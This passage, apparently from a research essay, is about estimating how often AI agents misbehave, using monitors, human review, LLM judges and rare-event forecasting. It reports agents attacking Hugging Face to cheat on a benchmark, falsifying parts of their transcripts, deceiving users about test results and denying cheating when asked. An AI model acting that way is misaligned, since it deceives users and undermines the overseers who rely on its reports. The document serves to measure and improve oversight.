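All of these figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. Hugging Face suffered one attack, and its engineers would have had little use for a rate per agent. Someone who wants to know how readily an agent joins in once it sees others cheating would look at the 58%. But even there, the 700 agents didn't decide independently, because they read each other's messages and gave each other work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR examined, nine had received work that could be traced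 back to it.

This makes the 700 cases much weaker evidence than 700 independent ones. If OpenAI repeated the experiment and the agents never found a way to communicate, the number of attackers might fall from 700 to zero. That would suggest the agents were better isolated, but it would be little evidence of whether the model had improved. The bot networks that Cresci and colleagues describe pose the same problem.

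Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The same model might have cheated far less on a benchmark with no broken tasks, so none of these percentages describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, or the unreleased model that took part, behaves in general.

The choice of unit matters for much more ordinary failures too. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of factual errors in real use, counts them in two ways:

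| Model | Share of claims that are incorrect | Share of responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5 Thinking made 65% fewer errors than o3 when measured by claims and 78% fewer when measured by responses. The two worst models also switch places, with o3 doing slightly better than GPT-4o by claims but slightly worse by responses. This may be partly because o3 makes more claims per response, which gives it more chances to get one wrong. The second column also counts only major errors, so the columns differ in more than the unit.

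A wrong fact isn't necessarily misbehavior, but the rate of deception also depends on the unit counted. If an agent lies once during an eight-hour task, its rate is 100% per task and perhaps 0.1% per action. As agents take on longer tasks, the rate per task could rise even if they became less likely to lie in each action.

### What developers have that bot researchers lacked

In some ways misbehavior should be easier to count than bots. A developer can draw a random sample from all the conversations it has stored, as Sharma and colleagues did. Twitter could sample its own accounts in the same way, and did, but most bot researchers had to use accounts that had tweeted a keyword or been lured by a decoy.

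Developers can also often read a model's reasoning, the notes it writes for itself before it answers. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) describes how OpenAI began monitoring GPT-5's reasoning in real use for signs of deception, which no leading developer had publicly said it was doing before. The closest equivalent for bots would be the operator's instructions, which nobody at Indiana University ever saw. But AISI found that neither reading the reasoning nor asking the model directly revealed all the cheating, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

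A third advantage is that developers can rerun a case under slightly different conditions, which nobody could do with a Twitter account. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI tests coding agents by resampling its employees' past traffic, and it separately measures how well it can detect misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehavior by simulating deployment on internal coding traffic. These tests keep the mix of tasks close to real use, unlike the average over 25 scenarios, but they represent OpenAI's staff better than its customers.

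Users' reactions are another source of evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehavior from the way users respond. This should work well when an agent deletes someone's files, but much less well when users are pleased with the result. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

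### What makes misbehavior harder to count

Whether software runs an account is a matter of fact, even if outsiders can't tell. Identifying deception or cheating usually involves judging what the model was trying to do, and people can disagree about this even with the whole record in front of them. InternetUA says that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. METR, whose investigators read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. AISI stresses that a model that cheats doesn't necessarily have anything like a human intent to deceive.

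One response is to count acts instead of motives, much as Cresci and colleagues recommend counting automation instead of malice. It is fairly clear, for example, whether an agent deleted a file without permission. But the count would mix deliberate cheating with honest mistakes, which a developer would want to fix in different ways.

Models also change faster than bots did. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Gray Swan's reports on two Gemini 4 models, dated six days apart in November, give cheating rates of 18.6% and 8.0%, so there is no single rate for "Gemini 4". A study of real use usually covers several models. About 60% of the conversations Sharma and colleagues examined were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rest with other models. By the time such a study appears, many of the people it covers will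 have moved to newer models.

Outsiders can mostly count only what people choose to report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the complaints into categories, and nobody has verified the events. Of the complaints, 121 describe severe harm and 217 (6.0%) involve reward hacking. That percentage is a share of complaints and can't be read as the rate at which agents cheat, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many users noticed something and didn't post about it. The collection is still useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong.

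METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can do with better access and how much work it takes. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data, and the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Even full logs can therefore contain errors introduced by the subjects of the study, which was never a problem with Twitter's records of its users' logins. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

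## How can a rate be estimated with an imperfect monitor and disputed labels?

AI developers hold their own logs, so they can borrow YouTube's method for measuring how often people watch videos that break its rules. Since 2018 YouTube had published how many videos it removed, but removals can rise either because there are more bad videos or because YouTube has become better at finding them. In *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, YouTube therefore announced a second figure, the percentage of all views that go to rule-breaking videos, which isn't affected by videos nobody watched. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube draws a sample of views each quarter, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the rate from their decisions, leaving out spam.

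Google hired Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor, to check the statistics. According to Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), Barnett read company documents, interviewed Google's data scientists, analyzed summary data and called the method "thoroughly sensible". His assessment is good evidence for the sampling design, but it provides little evidence about whether the reviewers labeled individual videos correctly.

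When misbehavior is very rare, reviewers have to read many randomly sampled transcripts to find even a few cases. If one transcript in 2,500 contains misbehavior, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about four cases. A monitor can help by flagging suspicious transcripts for review, as long as reviewers also check some of the transcripts it didn't flag.

### Reviewing both flagged and unflagged transcripts

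Suppose a developer wants to know how often its coding agent deceives users about whether its work passed the tests. Each task leaves one transcript, which records what the agent wrote and did. The developer could proceed like this:

1. Fix the estimand, here the share of customers' tasks in October in which the agent's final message deceives the user about the tests.
2. Draw 10 million transcripts at random from those tasks.
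3. Run the monitor on all of them, with a prompt and threshold chosen beforehand. It flags 50,000.
4. Draw 1,000 of the flagged transcripts and 2,000 of the unflagged ones at random, and mix them so that the reviewers don't know which is which.
5. Multiply each confirmed case by the number of transcripts it stands for, and state the uncertainty for both groups.

The reviewers confirm 80 of the flagged transcripts and none of the unflagged ones:

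| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 50,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Confirmed | 80 | 0 |
| Transcripts that each reviewed one stands for | 50 | 4,975 |
| Estimated cases | 4,000 | 0 |
| 95% limits | About 3,200 to 4,800 | 0 to about 14,900 |

The estimate is 4,000 cases, or 0.04% of transcripts. The monitor's flags are wrong 92% of the time, but this doesn't distort the estimate because the reviewers measured that error rate.

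The unflagged transcripts cause much more uncertainty. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 2,000 reviews is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.15%, or about 14,900 cases among the 9.95 million unflagged transcripts. Adding the 4,000 flagged cases gives an upper bound near 0.19%, almost five times the estimate. The reviews are therefore consistent with the monitor catching every case or only about a fifth of them. To bring the upper bound on missed cases below 4,000, the reviewers would need to read about 7,500 unflagged transcripts and find no cases.

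If the developer instead reviewed 3,000 transcripts drawn at random, without a monitor, the sample would contain about one case on average, and there would be a 30% chance of finding none. But finding none would give an upper bound of 0.1%, lower than the bound with the monitor. So the monitor gives the developer a solid lower bound (about 0.03%) and 80 real cases to study, but it doesn't help to show that misbehavior is rare.

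The developer could also have divided the reviews better. If it had reviewed 500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged transcripts and found the same proportion of cases in each group, the limit on hidden cases would have fallen by about 3,000, while the margin of error for the flagged cases would have grown by only about 350.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 0.1% of harmless unflagged transcripts, they would mistakenly confirm about two of the 2,000 they reviewed, and the weighting would turn those two into about 9,950 false cases. The estimate would rise from 0.04% to 0.14%, and most of it would be reviewer error.

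The same mistake matters much less among the flagged transcripts. Wrongly confirming 0.1% of the 46,000 harmless ones would add only 46 cases. Each confirmed case among the unflagged transcripts adds 4,975 to the total, so several people should check each one independently. This takes little work because there will be very few.

Reviewers can also miss cases. If they recognized only half of the ones they read, the true number of flagged cases would be 8,000 rather than 4,000, and the limit on hidden cases would double to about 30,000.

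### Choosing transcripts by their scores

A monitor that gives a score provides more information than one that only gives a flag. The developer can divide the transcripts into several bands by score and review some from each. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021), an early example, grouped Reddit comments into ten bands by how political a classifier rated them, and people labeled a sample from each band.

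*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a proposal for reporting under EU law, explains that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person makes the final decision.

Pinterest goes further and gives every item its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the daily share of views that go to content violating a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant so that no item has a chance of zero. Pinterest then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much.

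In a year of daily use, sampling by score as well as views found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. In a simulation where 0.5% of items were violations, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With such extreme weights, a few low-scoring items in the sample determine most of the result. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend favoring high scores only as much as necessary to find enough violations.

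Sampling by score can also raise the upper bound. Suppose the developer in the example splits the 2,000 reviews of unflagged transcripts equally between the 500,000 with the highest scores and the other 9.45 million. If most of the monitor's misses score just below the threshold, reviewers will now find many more of them. But if they find none in either sample, the upper bound on missed cases rises from 14,900 to about 28,000, because only 1,000 reviews now cover the 9.45 million lower-scoring transcripts.

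Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, encountered a related failure with credit card fraud. Their test data contained 142,404 transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. They tried three methods that used a model to help choose which transactions to label, and allowed each to label 2.5% of the data. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate in only 63 to 82% of runs, instead of the intended 95%. When transactions were chosen uniformly at random, the intervals contained it in 92% of runs.

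The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these frauds were unlikely to be sampled but had a large weight when they were. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of them underestimated both the rate and its uncertainty. Misbehavior that a monitor scores as almost certainly harmless would cause the same problem. The developer should therefore reserve a good part of the reviews for a random sample of low-scoring transcripts, even if this seems wasteful.

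### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced another way to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. The basic form of prediction-powered inference takes the monitor's estimate of the rate and subtracts the monitor's average error, measured on a random sample that people have labeled. It requires no assumptions about how the monitor works.

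Suppose people label 10,000 random transcripts from the example, and the monitor misses nothing. It flags about 50 of these transcripts, and four of those flags are correct. The monitor therefore overcounts by 46 in 10,000, or 0.46%. Subtracting this from the 0.5% that it flagged overall gives the correct rate, 0.04%.

But the four real cases in the labeled sample already gave a more precise estimate of 0.04%. The number of real cases would typically vary by about two from one sample to another, while the number of false alarms would vary by about seven. Using the monitor this way makes the confidence interval more than three times as wide as it would be without the monitor.

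A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the monitor less weight when its output is less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.08 and the gain is equivalent to about 9% more labels, which is small for running a language model on 10 million transcripts. The benefit in the worked example came from choosing which transcripts to review, which a better formula can't replace.

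The two approaches are closely related when a monitor outputs only yes or no. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the most efficient estimator for this case when people label a random sample. As in the worked example, it multiplies the share of confirmed cases in each group, flagged and unflagged, by the size of the group. With many labels, the tuned method is equivalent to this estimator. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians had used the basic and tuned estimators for decades under other names.

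When labels are scarce, the tuned method can do worse than human labels alone, because it has to learn how much weight to give the monitor from the same few labels. Mani and colleagues show that this happens when the monitor's output correlates too weakly with the truth. For normally distributed data and 50 labels, the correlation has to be above 0.14 for the method to do better. The weight is even harder to learn for rare events, since a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would contain only about one real case.

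Reusing labels can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations that fitted a predictor to the same labels later used to correct it. When 10% of the data had labels, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. A developer who improves a monitor's prompt by studying reviewed transcripts should therefore use different reviewed transcripts to estimate the rate.

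### Language models as reviewers

Human review is slow, so developers often have a second language model do the labeling instead. At Pinterest this cut the cost of labeling by more than 90% and made it about 15 times faster. The model's errors then affect the estimated rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for example, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report OpenAI's misbehavior rates without correcting for errors by the automated graders, which they acknowledge "may be imperfect".

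Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's rule of thumb is to leave its figures uncorrected if the labeling model's false positive rate is below about a tenth of the measured rate.

By that rule, a model that labels random transcripts in the example may wrongly confirm at most 0.004% of harmless ones. To show that the model meets this limit, the developer would need to test it on about 75,000 transcripts known to be harmless and get no false alarms. If the model reviews only the flagged transcripts, where 8% are real cases, it may wrongly confirm up to 0.8% of harmless ones, and the same test needs only 375 transcripts. It therefore makes sense to have language models review the flagged transcripts and people review the unflagged sample.

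The developer has to correct for the model's errors if they are too common to ignore. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction from medical screening and supply a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. They tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the human labels alone, although one was on an easier benchmark.

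The correction helps most when about half of the answers are positive, so rare misbehavior is close to the worst case. According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, if the misbehavior rate is 0.04%, a judge that catches 80% of cases is worth using only if its false positive rate is below about one in 5,000. The monitor in the example has a false positive rate of about one in 217, which is well above that limit.

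Chen and colleagues prefer the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. On comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, its 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, while those from the Rogan-Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide. Without any correction, the interval never contained the true value in some of the comparisons. (These were win rates near 50%, and the simulations in the same paper only go down to 10%, so the exact widths don't carry over to rare misbehavior.)

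The two papers disagree partly because their methods are meant for different uses. Lee and colleagues want to reuse old human labels on new data, where the share of positives may have changed. Their correction allows for this change, as long as the judge still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate. Prediction-powered inference doesn't allow for it, so it needs labels from a random sample of the data being measured.

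*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which reusing error rates across models made a comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was about 5 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but using one set of error rates for both made it look 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected figure was wrong by less, at 13 points.

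Developers replace their models every few months, and a monitor's error rates on the old model's transcripts may not apply to the new one's, particularly if the new model words its false claims more convincingly. Labeling new transcripts for each model is expensive, but without new labels, developers have to assume that the old error rates still apply.

### Planted cases

The developer could also measure the monitor's sensitivity directly by planting known cases among the real transcripts and counting how many it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does something similar with benchmark cases, and reports how often monitors miss misbehavior and how often they flag harmless behavior.

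If the monitor catches 80 of 100 planted cases, the 4,000 cases it found imply a total of 4,000 / 0.8 = 5,000. This estimate is far more precise than the upper bound of 18,900 from reviewing unflagged transcripts, but only if the planted cases are as easy to catch as the real ones. If the monitor catches only 25% of real cases, the total is 16,000. Finding no cases in the 2,000 reviewed transcripts doesn't rule this out, because there would still be a 9% chance of that result.

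People who write planted cases can include only the kinds of misbehavior they have thought of, and they may make the cases too obvious. Bot classifiers similarly missed many bots from unfamiliar families. Planted cases can still reveal a bad monitor, since nobody should rely on one that misses half of the obvious cases. But catching every planted case doesn't show that few real cases remain.

Planted cases are perhaps more useful for testing the reviewers. If the developer mixes 50 planted cases into the 3,000 transcripts and the reviewers recognize only 25, their results on the other transcripts need a large correction. The developer must leave the planted cases out of the count.

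### Several monitors and no labels

When medical researchers have several tests for a disease but no way to find out who really has it, they use latent class models. These models use the pattern of agreement between the tests to estimate how common the disease is and how accurate each test is. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the simplest versions assume the tests' errors are independent.

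With three monitors, a transcript can have eight patterns of results, from three flags to none. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each monitor's sensitivity and specificity. If the monitors' errors are independent, the seven shares are just enough to estimate all seven unknowns without human labels. Two monitors would not be enough, because they would give only three independent shares for five unknowns.

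Unfortunately, language models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose some customers run their tests on a separate server that doesn't appear in the transcript. All three monitors may then flag an honest agent for claiming that the tests passed. Because the monitors agree, a latent class model would classify these transcripts as real cases.

Recent measurements suggest that this is a serious problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

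effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) got an even lower figure of about 2.2 for nine judges from seven model families. Picking better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, had more strongly correlated errors.

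Some latent class models allow for dependence between tests, including those Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. But they add unknowns, and someone still has to decide which tests depend on each other. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simpler models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased results, but these were still much better than the results from treating one imperfect test as the truth. A developer with no human labels could therefore use such a model to get a rough estimate, though it isn't needed if the developer can review a few thousand transcripts.

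### Cases that come in clusters

The same formula applies when transcripts resemble each other. Suppose the 1,000 reviewed flags came from 100 randomly chosen customers, with ten transcripts each, and the correlation between transcripts from the same customer is 0.5. Replacing n in the denominator with 10, the number of transcripts per customer, gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182. The 95% limits for the flagged cases would widen from 3,200–4,800 to roughly 2,000–6,000.

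In the worked example, the developer drew transcripts individually, so the original limits are right for October even if the cases are clustered, but they are too narrow as a forecast for November. If 60 of the 80 confirmed cases came from one customer whose test server had broken, October would still have had about 4,000 cases, but fixing the server would leave about 1,000. Anyone who publishes a rate should therefore also report how many separate incidents produced the cases, as far as anyone can tell them apart, counting the Hugging Face attack as one.

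### When people disagree about what counts

All of these methods treat the reviewers' final decision as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that people either agree or have settled their disagreements by some agreed procedure, which is a large assumption to make about deception.

Suppose an agent ran the tests, saw them pass, changed one more line and reported that everything had passed. One reviewer may call this deception and another a careless mistake. Reviewers can settle many such cases in advance with written criteria, such as whether a claim has to be true of the final version of the code. Pinterest has policy experts review the instructions for its labeling model, and they found that the model's false positives were mostly borderline content. The company uses these cases to tighten the instructions. It also records which version of a policy each label used, and periodically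 relabels old samples so that rates stay comparable. This guards against the kind of label drift in which "content polluters" came to be labeled as bots.

At least two people should label each transcript independently, and the developer should publish how often they agreed. Overall agreement is almost useless for rare cases. Suppose two reviewers each call 80 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts deceptive, but only 50 of those are the same. They agree on 94% of transcripts, and kappa is 0.59, which many people would consider acceptable. But they agree on only 50 of the 110 transcripts that at least one of them called deceptive, and this figure is the most informative because the rate depends on those transcripts.

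Taking a majority vote hides such disagreements. If reviewers disagree because one of them misread the log, a third opinion is useful. If they disagree about whether careless mistakes are deception, the majority depends on whom the developer happened to hire. It is better to ask each reviewer simpler questions, such as whether the claim was false and whether the agent had seen the tests fail, and then publish a rate for each definition. In the example, the results might look like this:

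| Definition | Confirmed among 1,000 flags | Estimated cases | Rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the claim was false and the agent had seen the tests fail | 30 | 1,500 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Majority of three reviewers said "deceptive" | 80 | 4,000 | 0.04% | 0.19% |
| Broad: the claim was false for any reason | 130 | 6,500 | 0.065% | 0.21% |

The strict rate is relevant to someone who worries about dishonest models, and the broad rate to a customer deciding whether to trust the agent's reports. The majority rate lies in between and suits neither purpose. In this example, the choice of definition changes the upper bound much less than it changes the estimate, so a developer who wants to lower that bound would do better to review more unflagged transcripts than to keep debating the definition.

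### What a published rate should state

Fiedler ends with a checklist for studies that use language models as judges, most of which also applies here. Bot counting suggests some additions. Anyone who publishes a rate of misbehavior should state:

- **The property, population, unit and period, including what the count leaves out.** Twitter's 5% and Musk's 33% described different populations, so comparing them settled nothing.
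- **The version of the monitor and its threshold.** The same threshold on two occasions gave 9.9% and 51.8% bots among followers of German parties.
- **How many flagged and unflagged cases people reviewed, how they chose them, and how many they confirmed.** Gallwitz and Kreil checked only flagged accounts, so they couldn't tell how many bots Botometer had missed.
- **The monitor's error rates, and which data they come from.** The unweighted error rates that Varol and colleagues published would turn their own lower estimate into a negative number of bots.
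- **The labeling rules, the reviewers' agreement and the number of undecided cases.** The volunteers who labeled accounts for Botometer had no precise rules, and the team dropped the accounts they couldn't decide on.
- **A rate for each definition in dispute.** Researchers argued for years about whether Botometer's counts were wrong while using different definitions of a bot.
- **An interval, and which kinds of error it covers.** The range of 9 to 15% looks like a margin of error but wasn't one.
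- **How outsiders can check the labels.** Most of the researchers whom Gallwitz and Kreil contacted wouldn't share their lists of suspected bots. Transcripts are more private than tweets, so a developer may have to let an independent reviewer relabel a sample on its premises.

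## What can tests say about failures too rare to observe?

Sampling real transcripts works only for a model that people already use, and only for misbehavior common enough to turn up in the sample. Before a release, developers have to rely on tests, and a test without failures proves little. By the rule of three, a developer needs about three million runs without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million runs. Estimating a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 million runs, because that precision requires about 100 failures.

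Most tests are far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study of an OpenAI model that found no case of one misbehavior in 2,800 runs. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.1%. At that rate, a model answering a billion queries a day would fail a million times a day.

A failure can be rare because few users send the query that triggers it, or because the model only occasionally gives a bad answer to that query. Tests that take one answer per query mostly miss the second kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When they took each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per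 request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

### Extending the trend in the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They start from each query's "elicitation probability" p, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior. The more queries there are, the riskier the riskiest one tends to be, and the team assumes that this growth follows a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the share of queries above a score s should then follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

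log(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for s and convert s back into a probability.

The formula implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Riskiest query among | Chance of a bad answer to it | Basis |
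|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce a failure about once in every 60 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling from the probabilities a model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast what would happen with far more. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table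 gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative, but some of its forecasts are too far off to be useful. Its forecasts tend to err on the safer side, since 34% were too low, compared with 72% of those from the bell curve.

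Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test. They suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and they have no data showing that the linear trend holds that far.

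The choice of queries also matters because small changes in wording can have large effects. When Angell and colleagues asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. For one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings, the chance was 19%.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among unseen queries, and report that the forecasts were reliable. But they randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set. Nearly every request in the deployment set therefore also had rewordings in the test set, which probably made forecasting easier.

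### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Jones and colleagues need a value of p for each of the riskiest queries, and p may itself be tiny. Importance sampling can estimate it with far fewer samples. The evaluator alters the model so that it fails often, samples answers from the altered model, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration:

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × p(x) / q(x) over k sampled answers

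Here p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model writes it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The evaluator needs access to both models' token probabilities to calculate p(x) and q(x).

Suppose that a model fails ten times in a million runs, in two different ways. One alteration makes both failures 25,000 times as common, and another mostly amplifies failure A:

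| | Original rate | Even alteration | Weight | Uneven alteration | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 2 in a million | 5% | 0.00004 | 25% | 0.000008 |
| Failure B | 8 in a million | 20% | 0.00004 | 0.01% | 0.08 |

With the even alteration, 1,000 runs produce about 250 failures. The estimate is 250 × 0.00004 / 1,000, or ten in a million, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 5% of the rate, and direct sampling would take 33 million runs to reach that precision.

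With the uneven alteration, 1,000 runs also produce about 250 failures, but there is a 90% chance that none of them is failure B. The estimate is then two in a million, a fifth of the true rate. If B appears once, its large weight raises the estimate to 82 in a million. The estimator is still unbiased, because the many low estimates and few very high ones average out to the true rate of ten in a million, but an evaluator who runs the test once will probably get a low estimate.

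The evaluator would also have no warning. In a sample without failure B, all the failures have the same weight, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 2.2 in a million. If the altered model can't produce failure B at all, even unlimited sampling gives an estimate of two in a million.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in a formula:

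variance = (μ² / N) × [(1 − r) / r + D / r]

μ is the true rate, N the number of runs and r the altered model's failure rate. D measures how unevenly the alteration amplifies different failures, and is zero if it amplifies them all equally. Both alterations in the example have an r of about 25%, but D is zero for the first and about 1,600 for the second. The true standard error of the second is therefore 2.5 times the rate being estimated. A high failure rate in the altered model is easy to observe, but it doesn't show that D is small.

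False alarms can also inflate the estimate. An ordinary answer is about as likely under both models, so its weight in the example is about 1.3. If the judge (the model that labels answers as failures) wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 1,000, these false alarms alone add 1.3 / 1,000 to the estimate, which is 130 times the true rate. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs, but it still estimates the apparent prevalence, which includes the judge's false alarms.

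### Three ways to alter a model

The work on language models began with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They studied rare inputs rather than rare answers, estimating how often random text of a certain kind would make each of three very small models choose a particular next token. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and they measured these with about 4.3 billion samples. The estimation methods they tested could each use only 65,536 samples. Importance sampling did best, but it depends on finding at least one input that triggers the output.

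Later teams applied the idea to the answers a model might give to a fixed prompt:

| Source | Alteration | Models | Rarest events checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Steering the model's internal activity | Five models, including Phi-4 | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling |
| Yang, Mittal and colleagues | Training the model to fail | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computation for very rare events |
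| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reversing the safety training | Qwen3-8B | A few in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

Angell and colleagues compare a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activity while it writes. Adding more of the difference produces more failures but also makes the answers less like the original model's. They therefore blend the altered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and search for the combination that gives the most stable estimate.

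The estimates generally agreed with direct sampling, but the direct samples contained only 10,000 answers per request and couldn't measure rates much below one in 10,000. Some of the published probabilities are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion, and although they may be right, the comparison with direct sampling doesn't test them.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing events whose probability they can calculate precisely, such as whether a certain word appears in the next 50 tokens. They train a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. The penalty increases automatically when the importance weights, which correct for sampling from the copy, become too uneven. For a typical GPT-2 event rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates made from 128 samples after training were within a factor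 of about 15 of the true probability.

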